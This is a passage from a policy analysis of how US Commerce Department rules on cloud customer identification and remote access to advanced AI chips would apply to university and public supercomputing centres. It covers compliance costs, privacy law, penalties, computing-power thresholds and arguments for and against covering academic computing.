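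The proposal isn't entirely consistent about whether customers can use an account before they are verified. It would require the CIP to verify a customer before opening an account, but also to set terms for using the account while verification is pending, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this early use. The safest policy for a computing centre would be to open accounts only after verification. A three-day wait might lose a company a sale, but researchers already wait days or weeks for an allocation.

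Most centres could refuse or suspend an account without new powers, but they would probably have to add a written appeals procedure and a record of how staff resolved each discrepancy.

### Records, certificates and inspections

The centre would have to keep a customer's records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. If a doctoral student in Lisbon used the machine for five years, the centre would hold the details from her application for at least seven. The records would have to include a copy or description of any document the centre relied on, an account of any other checks, and their results. Only staff who needed the records could see them, and the centre would have to protect them with encryption or similar measures.

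Academic centres' detailed rules on closing accounts mainly cover files and access. When a project at NERSC is not renewed, a user who belongs to no other project can log in for 14 days but cannot run jobs, and then has 60 days to retrieve data. After another 30 days, NERSC deactivates the account and deletes its password and login token. ALCF deletes an account and the user's files after 90 days of inactivity, but keeps the entry in its accounts database. Neither timetable sets a period for keeping evidence of identity. A centre would have to store that evidence separately so that staff did not delete it when closing the account.

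Under section 7.304, the centre would also have to send Commerce a certification form when it set up the programme, and another each year. The form would cover:

- how the centre verifies foreign persons and keeps their information accurate
- how it detects malicious activity and large training runs
- its services and customers in foreign countries, its total number of customers and the number of staff who provide the service
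- the number and location of its own foreign beneficial owners
- every account held by a foreign customer it has not verified, with the date the account opened and a plan for resolving the problem

The centre could easily count its users, because funding agencies ask for similar figures. It could also easily answer the question about unverified accounts if it never opened an account before finishing the check. But university staff would have to remember some smaller duties, such as telling the Commerce Department when the person in charge of the programme changes.

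If Commerce asked for the written CIP, the centre would have ten days to supply it. The deadline covers only the document describing the programme, not the records of individual users, which makes it easier to meet. Commerce would point out any shortcomings and set a reasonable time to correct them. It could also carry out a wider compliance assessment at any time and request an audit. Universities are used to audits of their grants and export controls, but computing centre staff who normally manage storage quotas would need help from the university's lawyers.

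### Penalties

A centre could break the rule by failing to maintain a CIP, missing a certification or giving Commerce false information. Section 7.309 would allow a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $250,000 limit rises with inflation and had reached $377,700 by 2025. Before imposing a penalty, Commerce would have to explain it in writing and give the centre 30 days to object.

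The second figure is hard to apply to free computing. If Commerce valued an allocation at what the researcher paid, twice the value would be zero and the fixed maximum would apply. If it used an assumed market price of $1 per GPU-hour, an award of 2 million node-hours on Frontier (8 million GPU-hours) would be worth $8 million, and the maximum penalty would be $16 million. The proposal does not specify which method to use. It is also unclear whether ten unverified accounts would count as ten violations or as a single violation for a faulty programme.

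Criminal penalties would apply only to wilful violations and include a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. An administrator could face prison for knowingly certifying a programme that did not exist, but not for forgetting a deadline. The ban on false statements also covers those made to Commerce "indirectly through any other person". An investigator who knowingly vouched for a false identity might therefore be liable if the centre relied on her word in its certification, whereas at present she would be more likely to lose her allocation.

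### What it would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated costs from the hours that staff would spend, at $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Both rates are average wages, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. Checking one new customer would take about 20 minutes and cost about $39. The centre with 300 new foreign accounts would pay:

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
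|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Developing a CIP (once) | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Checking 300 accounts | $11,700 | $11,700 |
| Updating the CIP | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Annual certification | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| **First year** | **$29,547** | **$66,187** |
| **Each later year** | **$18,301** | **$54,941** |

The high estimate assumes three updates a year, which is unlikely for a university whose services change slowly. The table leaves out the $4,084 to $11,000 a year that Commerce estimated for handling foreign resellers and training reports, because this centre has no resellers and would rarely, if ever, have a training run to report.

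At the low estimate, each new foreign account costs about $98 in the first year. A small college with only five such accounts would pay about $18,000, or $3,600 per account, because most of the work is the same however many users there are. It might therefore decide not to work with foreign collaborators.

Commenters thought Commerce's figures were much too low. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on a single customer review. At those prices, 300 reviews would cost between $150,000 and $1.35 million. One of the coalition's members estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a CIP. The company would have to hire a firm to check identity documents, rebuild its sign-up process and create secure storage for the results.

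In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments, Voci (2024) also argued that small providers would need new compliance teams and would have less money to stop actual abuse. He asked for lighter duties for them, with the Census Bureau's industry categories as a guide. Large companies objected too. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

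The comparison with banks is a poor guide to a university's costs. Banks also examine where a customer's money comes from and look for signs of money laundering, which can take much longer than confirming that a physicist works in Lisbon. An academic centre can add a check to its already slow application process, while a cloud company may have to redesign a website that opens accounts within minutes. The coalition's complaint that Commerce underestimated the number of new accounts does not affect this example, because the figure of 300 in this example is within Commerce's range of 100 to 1,000.

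Commerce's estimate left out real costs. It allowed 80 hours of a manager's time to develop a CIP and none of a lawyer's, although it allowed at least 16 hours of a lawyer's time to review each update. It included nothing for software or storage. It also counted only new accounts that the rule would cover, although the centre would have to check everyone to determine who is covered.

If the centre spent five minutes establishing that each of its other 2,700 applicants was a U.S. person, that would take 225 hours and cost $26,550. The preamble refers to "existing and prospective customers", so the centre might also have to check its current foreign users. If it had 1,000 of them, that would add $39,000. With 16 hours of a lawyer's time to review the CIP, the first-year total would be about $98,000, excluding software. This is more than three times Commerce's low estimate but less than a tenth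 of the coalition's $1 million.

The staff time required would depend on what Commerce accepted as verification. If an investigator's approval and a letter from a foreign university were enough, 20 minutes per person would be realistic. If every collaborator had to show a passport on a video call, it would take far longer, because staff would have to schedule calls across time zones and deal with poor scans and unfamiliar documents.

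### Privacy

CDT objected that the proposal would make providers collect sensitive information about everyone and keep it about all foreign customers, however little risk they posed. A store of passport copies and login histories would attract hackers. CDT wanted Commerce to require less information for a shorter time, and to make providers promptly destroy documents once they had established that someone was a U.S. person.

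A university could avoid part of this problem by collecting less. It would not need an American student's passport if her enrolment already showed that she was in the country. For foreign customers, the proposal would accept a description of a document instead of a copy, so staff could look at a passport and record only its type, number and country. But the centre would still have to keep the address and login history for two years after the last use. Commerce said law enforcement needed that long to obtain the information if it suspected an account of hosting malicious activity.

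The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) restricts what universities can disclose from their students' records without consent. Commerce did not address student records or mention FERPA in its proposal, though it stated in general terms that the rule would not conflict with any federal rules.

FERPA would probably interfere little with the identity duties, because it restricts disclosure rather than collection. The centre would keep the records and send Commerce mainly totals and descriptions of its procedures. FERPA also protects only students at the university that holds the record, and most foreign customers would be enrolled or employed elsewhere. A training report that named one of the university's own students would be harder to square with the law. The university would need the student's consent, a subpoena or another of FERPA's exceptions, much as cloud companies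 might under the Stored Communications Act.

European law poses a more serious problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations outside Europe that offer services to people there, even free of charge. A centre that only lets an American professor add a colleague in Lisbon might fall outside the regulation, since the centre is not seeking European users. A programme that accepts applications from European universities would have a weaker argument that the regulation does not apply.

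CDT considered the proposed retention period inconsistent with the GDPR's requirement to keep no more personal data than necessary. Commerce had asked about European and Californian privacy law in 2021. It answered in the proposal that the information was either not protected or fell within "relevant exemptions", which it did not identify. California's consumer privacy law generally applies only to businesses run for profit, so it is not a concern for universities.

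The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data to meet a legal duty, but only a duty under the law of the European Union or one of its members. An American centre would instead have to argue that it had a legitimate interest in obeying American law, and that this outweighed the user's interest in privacy. It could probably justify checking her identity, but would find it harder to justify keeping two years of login records for a user suspected of nothing.

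Voci warned that European regulators could react badly to any new way for the American government to obtain Europeans' data, and urged Commerce to protect the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies move such data across the Atlantic. Non-profit universities generally cannot join that framework. If the University of Lisbon sent staff records to an American centre to confirm a researcher's identity, the university would need another legal basis for the transfer, such as a contract with standard privacy clauses. It would be simpler for the researcher to ask her university for a letter and send it to the centre herself.

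## Export licences for remote access and how they differ from customer identification

Commerce's proposal on identifying customers is dormant, but a different Commerce rule has restricted the remote use of powerful chips since 19 November 2026. It is an export control aimed at data centres outside the United States that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It almost certainly does not apply to American campus clusters, but a public supercomputer in Switzerland or Singapore that runs on American chips could need a licence to serve some of its users.

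### Identifying a customer and needing permission to serve one

If a researcher at a company in Shenzhen wanted time on an American university's GPUs, the 2024 proposal would require the university to verify her identity and keep the evidence. The university could then give her access, and Commerce would receive a report about her only if she trained a large AI model. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict the accounts of particular people or countries, but only after making findings about them.

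A licensing rule, by contrast, forbids a provider to serve certain parties, or to serve them beyond a certain amount, until the government issues a licence. The rule need not explicitly require identity checks, because a provider must know whom it is serving to tell whether it needs a licence.

The checks also differ. A passport can establish who a researcher is, but licensing usually depends on who owns her employer. A university could break the identification rule by losing its records on a harmless physicist. Even with complete records, it could break a licensing rule by serving a company it had no licence to serve.

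### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export controls apply mainly to things that leave the country. Nvidia needs a licence to ship an H100 to Beijing. If a customer in Beijing rents an H100 in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia, and only the customer's code, data and results cross the border.

The Bureau of Industry and Security regarded renting out computers as a service, not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

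The opinion suited universities well because grid computing, in which institutions pool their computers over a network, was largely an academic practice in 2009. At that time, nobody restricted the sale of ordinary data-centre chips to China. When the bureau began to do so in October 2022, the opinion left a large gap in the controls, since Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent thousands of them.

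### What the November 2026 rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap by restricting chip transfers, without classifying renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain entities.

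Those entities are the ones that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the bureau's list of countries under American arms embargoes. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Lisbon is therefore a restricted customer, even if all its staff are Portuguese.

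The new control depends on where the customer's headquarters are, so it can apply even when the data centre is in Norway or Japan. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly described the rule as restricting exports to data centres in the embargoed countries, which the bureau had already restricted.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Export regulations treat a change in how someone uses an item in a foreign country as a kind of transfer. If a data centre in Norway bought its chips for Norwegian customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even if the owner or operator had no role in the original export. The firm adds that a licence is still needed if the chips are built into a foreign-made server,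 because the usual exception for foreign products with a small American content does not apply.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The bureau will review applications case by case. It also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful.

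The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must check whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This check is wider than the headquarters test. A Portuguese company with a Chinese minority shareholder may not need a licence, but the data centre would still have to find out about the shareholder. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would set a 25 percent ownership threshold and list the personal details that a provider must collect.

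The rule also contains a reporting duty, but it concerns shipments of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of smuggling from these countries too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, and the bureau has instructions for filing them on its website. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre is not headquartered in the United States, so its suppliers will need a licence for its next GPU machine, whoever its users are.

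Commerce has moved much faster on this rule than on the identification proposal. It issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal, that act does not depend on a president renewing an emergency every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

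### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that export regulations use for chips. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 at 16-bit precision:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s or about 2,400 of its older A100s would also reach the threshold. The H100 figure agrees with the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs.

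TPP measures speed, so how long a customer uses the chips does not matter. A customer that uses 1,000 H100s for an afternoon is over the threshold, while one that uses 700 for two years is under it. Running 760 H100s for a year at 40 percent efficiency could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be much more than enough to train the Swiss model Apertus, but it is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's interim test. The licensing rule would therefore apply to much smaller projects than the training report would have under that test.

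The table shows what share of each public machine listed would be enough to reach 12 million TPP. The three American machines are included only for scale.

| Machine | Total processing performance | Share that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jetstream2 (US) | 1.8 million | The whole machine falls short |
| HiPerGator, 2025 upgrade (US) | 18 million | 66% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 170 million | 7% |
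| Frontier (US) | 231 million | 5% |

A small foreign university cluster could not reach the threshold even if it allocated all its chips to Chinese users, but Alps could reach it with one large project.

The measure is harder to apply to a shared machine. A researcher on Alps might usually run jobs on 64 chips but have permission to run one on 2,000. Morrison Foerster says the control applies when "access" exceeds the threshold, which could mean what she may use or what she actually uses. A centre could avoid the problem by capping the size of such users' jobs. It would also have to decide whether to count its restricted users' computing power separately or together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies" and Wiley to power for "an entity", so a cautious centre would count it together.

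The total can also include several sites, because the rule combines "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. European research centres often connect their machines. A federation that automatically sent jobs to whichever machine was free might count as linked, but a fast network and a common login probably would not be enough.

### Machines inside the United States

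The bureau's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but its more detailed explanation uses the phrase "data centers, wherever located", which on its own would include a cluster in Florida.

The new control probably does not apply to data centres in the United States, because it requires a licence only for an export (from the United States), a reexport (from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer (within a foreign country). The University of Florida does none of these when it buys GPUs from an American dealer, even if a factory in Taiwan made them. It also does not export a chip by giving someone in Shenzhen a login, since the 2009 opinion still applies to machines in the United States. The bureau's press release also describes the problem as one of data centres in third countries.

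A Chinese company may need an export licence to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but the licensing rule does not stop it from renting the same number in Virginia. This is odd for a rule about Chinese access to American chips. One possible defence is that American officials can more easily inspect a data centre in Virginia or cut off its customers. But without a customer identification rule, they may not know that a Chinese company is renting the chips.

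An American university would come under the rule if it sent GPUs abroad, for example to a branch campus or a laboratory in Singapore. It would then need to consider who would use them. It might also need a licence just to send them to Singapore, unless it qualified for the exemption for American companies. The exemption in the bureau's summary is for "companies", so a university would be wise to confirm that it counts as one.

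### Universities, public bodies and research

The licence requirement depends on what a data centre does with its chips. In its explanation, the bureau places the duty on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", which fits a national supercomputing centre as well as a cloud company. The explanation does not mention payment, so a foreign public centre that gives away computing time should assume that the rule covers it.

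Universities in China are very probably restricted customers. The bureau's summary refers to "companies" with headquarters in the restricted countries, but its more detailed explanation uses the broader term "entity". The bureau has long treated universities as entities. Its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special licences, includes several Chinese universities, such as Beihang in Beijing.

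The headquarters test sorts academic users differently from the 2024 proposal, which depends on citizenship, residence and location. The table assumes each user counts as a customer under the proposal. For the licensing rule, it assumes a machine outside the United States and more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

| User | Foreign customer under the 2024 proposal? | Restricted under the November 2026 rule? |
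|---|---|---|
| Chinese doctoral student at a university in Ohio | No | No |
| Chinese citizen who works for the University of Lisbon | Yes | No |
| Portuguese professor at the University of Hong Kong | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher at Xiamen University's campus in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American engineer in Texas who works for a Chinese company's subsidiary | No | Yes |

NYU Shanghai and Duke Kunshan University are restricted customers under the rule's wording because they have their headquarters in China. American universities helped to found them and share in running them, and the bureau probably did not have them in mind. The rule would not cover their researchers' use of a machine in New York or North Carolina.

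The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted entity, directly or indirectly, so a Swiss professor who runs a large job for a colleague at Tsinghua University could make the computing centre subject to it. Jointly written papers are as hard to classify under this rule as they were for the training report.

The bureau's summary exempts only one type of use, "commercial recommender systems" (programs that choose which products or videos to show people), because they do not pose the same threat. Research has no exemption, so a Chinese university would need a licence to simulate the climate on thousands of GPUs in Norway, while a Chinese social media company could rank videos on the same GPUs without one.

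Universities rely heavily on the general exclusion for fundamental research in export regulations. It covers technology and software that result from research the scientists intend to publish, but not the equipment they use. A plan to publish would therefore not remove the need for a licence for the chips, though it might help persuade the bureau to grant one.

### The steps before the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's attempt to control advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy fairly freely, embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most others could buy up to a national limit, which Perkins Coie put at 790 million TPP. An exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm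 Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. Many foreign universities could have bought a sizeable cluster without a licence.

The diffusion rule also indirectly affected cloud services inside the United States, by controlling the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Its text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, warned providers to take care when helping to train such a model for an entity from a restricted country, because the customer might then send the weights abroad without a licence. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) concluded that in these cases providers should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. This would have mattered very little to a campus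 cluster, which could not train a model that large, and the control did not apply to models that researchers published.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of it, including the control on model weights.

When the bureau dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it also issued guidance on training AI models for parties with headquarters in China and the other embargoed countries. Under the guidance, a licence may be necessary if someone knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This applies to chip exporters, foreign data centres, and Americans who provide any support or service for the training, wherever the machine is. An American university that knowingly helped a Chinese military-intelligence body to train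 a model could therefore break the law without exporting any chips. A foreign public centre would have to watch for the same uses of its American chips.

In January 2026 Commerce relaxed the rules for selling some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if the seller meets certain conditions. One condition, close to the idea behind the 2024 proposal, requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the text filed with the Federal Register. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the seller must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

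These conditions apply only to buyers who need that licence. A university in Beijing that bought H200s would have to screen people who logged in from elsewhere, but a campus in Ohio or a public centre in Lisbon would not. The conditions still show that the bureau can require customer checks through a chip licence, without making a rule about cloud providers.

The bureau tightened its interpretation of the existing chip controls on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips are going to another country outside the United States. An exporter would therefore need a licence to send advanced GPUs to a Chinese university's campus in Malaysia. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing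 Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had. The November rule then extended the headquarters test from buyers of the chips to people who use them over a network.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that Commerce could control a foreign person's use of restricted items over a network, including chips located in Virginia, as it already controls shipments. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, but it does not appear to have become law.

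The act would let Commerce require an American campus to get a licence before giving certain foreign users access to its GPUs. Commerce would first have to write rules specifying the users, the chips and the amounts. If it chose the same threshold as in the November rule, most campus clusters would probably not need a licence. HiPerGator, for example, would need one only if it gave restricted users two-thirds of its new GPUs. But if Commerce set no minimum, a single login by a restricted user could require a licence. The act would change less for a foreign public centre with American chips, because the November rule already applies to it.

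The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, relies on voluntary reporting by cloud providers. Neither chamber appears to have passed it. If an American campus counted as a provider, the bill would give it a way to report but would not require it to. The bill would matter even less to a foreign public centre.

### What binds an American public centre today

No federal rule requires an American public computing centre to run a Customer Identification Program or report a foreign user's training run. The centre also does not generally need an export licence to give a foreign user remote access, though several other laws limit whom it can serve.

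Treasury sanctions matter most in everyday work. They forbid Americans to provide most services, including free ones, to people in Iran, Cuba and North Korea, or to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons. The Treasury can fine an organisation that broke the rules without knowing it, which gives centres a strong reason to screen names and locations even though no rule prescribes how to do it.

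A centre may need an export licence when it provides more than computing time, such as when a user abroad can download controlled software from the cluster or a member of staff sends that user controlled technical data. It may also need one to release controlled technology to a foreign national on campus. But the restriction on helping with weapons or military intelligence applies to everything an American university does, including renting out or giving away GPU time.

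The terms of a grant are often stricter than the law. The Entity List restricts exports of items, so on the 2009 view it does not by itself prevent a professor at Beihang from using a computer in the United States. ACCESS would still refuse the professor, because the National Science Foundation's policy excludes anyone associated with an organisation on that list. A private university that had bought a cluster with its own money could probably let the same professor use it, if the work had no connection with weapons or military intelligence and no sanctions applied.

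## Arguments for and against covering public computing

The National Science Foundation's rules are meant to keep researchers from listed Chinese universities off the machines that ACCESS allocates. In January 2026 the chairman of a House committee alleged that the rules were failing and that institutions tied to the Chinese military had logins. The dispute produced some of the best public evidence on how well academic computing centres know their users. That evidence bears on whether Commerce should include the centres if it revives its 2024 proposal.

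Supporters of covering public computing can argue that people refused by commercial clouds would otherwise turn to universities, that the same rules should apply to the same hardware whoever owns it, and that the government can't judge a risk it doesn't measure. Opponents can argue that public machines are too small to train dangerous models, that the centres already know their users, and that the rule would burden research for little gain in security. Few people have made these arguments about universities directly. Most of the arguments are adapted from what companies and think tanks told the Commerce Department about commercial clouds, or from what universities said about other rules.

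### What is known about misuse

In a letter of 15 January, the House Select Committee on China (2026) urged the NSF to cut all Chinese entities off from ACCESS. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that some of them had obtained approved access and login credentials. He named the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to China's arms industry. He added that one ACCESS machine at Texas A&M University contains Nvidia H100s, which need a licence for export to China.

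The committee's evidence was that Chinese universities appear on the ACCESS login menu, where users choose their university and then log in with their university password. A reporter who searched the menu for "China" saw dozens of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026). The menu comes from CILogon, a shared login service that recognises universities in many countries through linked academic networks. A university's name on it means that people there could identify themselves to ACCESS, but it doesn't show that any of them had joined a project, which requires an American investigator, or used a GPU. Moolenaar also asked the NSF which Chinese entities it had approved for computing time and on which projects, so he apparently did not know.

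In May the House Select Committee on China announced, in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026), that the NSF had identified "a number of ineligible users" and closed their accounts. The committee did not disclose how many there were, where they worked or what they had run. They may have included people at military universities, but ACCESS was also closing accounts for more routine reasons. ACCESS's *2026-03-17* (2026), the minutes of its executive council's March meeting, describes a plan to warn users who had registered with Gmail addresses, give them a week, remind them, and then shut them out.

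Moolenaar feared that remote access let Chinese institutions get round export controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made the same argument a few days later and called remote access a loophole (FDD, 2026). Remote use of a chip located in the United States is normally lawful because the chip is not exported, but it could still defeat the purpose of the controls.

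Another congressional report, *Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on China and the House intelligence committee, counts about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 in which research supported by the Energy Department involved Chinese partners. About 2,200 of them had partners in China's defence research and industrial base. That is a lot of collaboration with institutions the government distrusts, but the figures don't show whether the Chinese co-authors used American computers.

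The evidence about commercial clouds is firmer. In August 2024 Reuters reported that public tender documents showed at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had paid a Chinese intermediary about $28,000 for an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s. The purchase appears to have been legal, and the documents did not specify the project. The Reuters report showed that Chinese institutions wanted these chips and could rent them, but not that they used them for anything dangerous.

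There is also little public evidence about hackers, the original reason for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its proposal that foreign attackers had used American cloud services for espionage and theft, but its summary of the threat named no cases. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that the government had published little about the exact threat or how identity checks would help, nearly a decade after the president declared a national emergency over hacking. The government may well have better evidence that it keeps secret.

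Attackers have misused academic supercomputers. In May 2020, intruders used stolen login credentials to get into several in Europe, including Britain's ARCHER, and installed cryptocurrency-mining software on some of them. They took over real researchers' accounts rather than opening new ones under false names.

### Would bad actors move to universities?

If Commerce regulated Amazon and left universities alone, it might only move the problem. That argument has three premises:

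1. Identity checks would stop some bad actors from renting commercial machines.
2. Some of them would then look for computing time at a university.
3. Universities would let them in with weaker checks.

Many commenters doubted that identity checks would stop anyone dangerous. ITIF expected attackers to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies, or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, filed by a trade group whose members include large cloud providers, made similar points. It cited a warning from a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications that know-your-customer rules could enlarge the market for fake identities. Both groups gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It hid behind hijacked routers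 and used valid accounts, so identity checks at a cloud provider would not have stopped it.

CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint statement by several trade associations, goes further and predicts that the identity programme "will do little" for national security. These associations represent companies that would have to pay for the checks, so their prediction warrants some scepticism. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who had no such interest, called customer identification "an important and appropriate first step" while accepting that it would not prevent all misuse. CDT supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American infrastructure, but objected on grounds of privacy and the Stored Communications Act. It did not argue that the checks would fail, though it is sometimes counted among the doubters.

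The first premise therefore probably holds in a weak form, in that checks would stop careless attackers and hinder others. But this weakens the rest of the argument, because an attacker who can fool Amazon has no reason to go to a university. The people who would move are those who can't fake a convincing company identity but can persuade a professor to add them to a project, and there can't be many of them.

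Identity checks would not turn away a Chinese institute that applied in its own name, either. Amazon would verify the institute and continue to serve it. The institute would need another provider only if Commerce also used its power to restrict particular accounts or countries.

Most people turned away by American cloud companies would find a foreign one easier to use than a university, because it would ask for payment rather than a research proposal and would not make them wait for a panel to meet. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought that both honest and malicious AI developers might move abroad if only American providers had to file training reports. CDT warned that foreign customers who left over privacy might end up on less secure services, which could increase the risk of misuse. The one attraction of an American university is that its GPUs may be free, but someone with the money for a serious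 attack or a large model is unlikely to depend on that.

Universities differ in how likely they are to let such people in. Applying through a national competition such as INCITE would be a slow and conspicuous way to get a server for hacking. On a campus cluster where professors can add whomever they like, a plausible email might be enough. But the European break-ins suggest that stealing a login is easier than either, and the thief also takes over an identity that the centre has already checked. Better passwords and two-step logins would do more to prevent this than collecting passport details.

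The argument that exempting public computing would leave a gap is weak as applied to skilled hackers. It is stronger as applied to specific institutions that commercial clouds would have to refuse, if Commerce ever required such refusals. Those institutions might then find it easiest to get GPUs from a university that has its own cluster with no federal grant conditions attached.

### The same machine, the same duty

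A parity argument doesn't depend on anyone moving. It runs as follows:

1. A foreign user can train the same model on a public machine as on a commercial one with the same chips.
2. The finished model is equally dangerous in either case.
3. The duty to report it should depend on the danger, not on who owns the machine.

It is hard to dispute that the same chips can produce the same model whoever owns them. An H100 does the same arithmetic whether it belongs to Texas A&M or Amazon, and anyone who copies the finished model can use it in the same way. The dispute is over whether this shared danger justifies giving public computing centres the same know-your-customer duties as commercial cloud providers.

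The main academic case for know-your-customer rules in AI supports treating all owners of computing power alike, at least for very large runs. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the government require providers of computing power to identify customers whose use exceeds a threshold. The government would set the threshold with industry and keep adjusting it to cover the most advanced models without burdening other customers. They saw this as having an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but a seller can't take back a chip after shipping it.

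*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) developed the idea, arguing that providers could keep records for the government, verify what customers were doing and enforce rules against them. It argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, because information they mostly already have can show how much computing a job used and whether it was training a model or running one. BSA was less optimistic, telling Commerce that providers often can't tell what a customer is doing.

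Under a threshold based on computing capacity, a university with a very large machine would have the same duty as a company with one, because ownership would make no difference to the danger the threshold is supposed to measure. Operators of small clusters, public or private, would have no such duty.

Commenters on Commerce's proposal found problems with any threshold. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought a computing threshold was imperfect but probably the best option. If it were too low, officials would get more reports than they could review, and if it were too high, they would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. A developer could also split a training run among several providers so that none of them saw enough to report. ITIF objected that malicious users could stay just below the threshold.

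Feldgoise and Dohmen also asked why Commerce wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had already trained and anyone could download, so they did not need to train a model themselves. This is a good objection to the training report, but it applies equally to companies and universities, so it does not justify exempting one and not the other.

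A better objection is that the danger of a training run depends partly on who is likely to be doing it. Commercial clouds sell to strangers, whereas a foreign team gets a large award on the Frontier supercomputer only after scientists have read its proposal and a federal laboratory has signed an agreement with its employer. A rule designed to make Amazon find out what its customers are doing would therefore add much less at Frontier. But this justifies lighter duties only where someone has examined the project, and on many campus clusters nobody outside the professor's group has. A fair comparison would consider how much a provider knows about its users' projects rather than whether it makes a profit.

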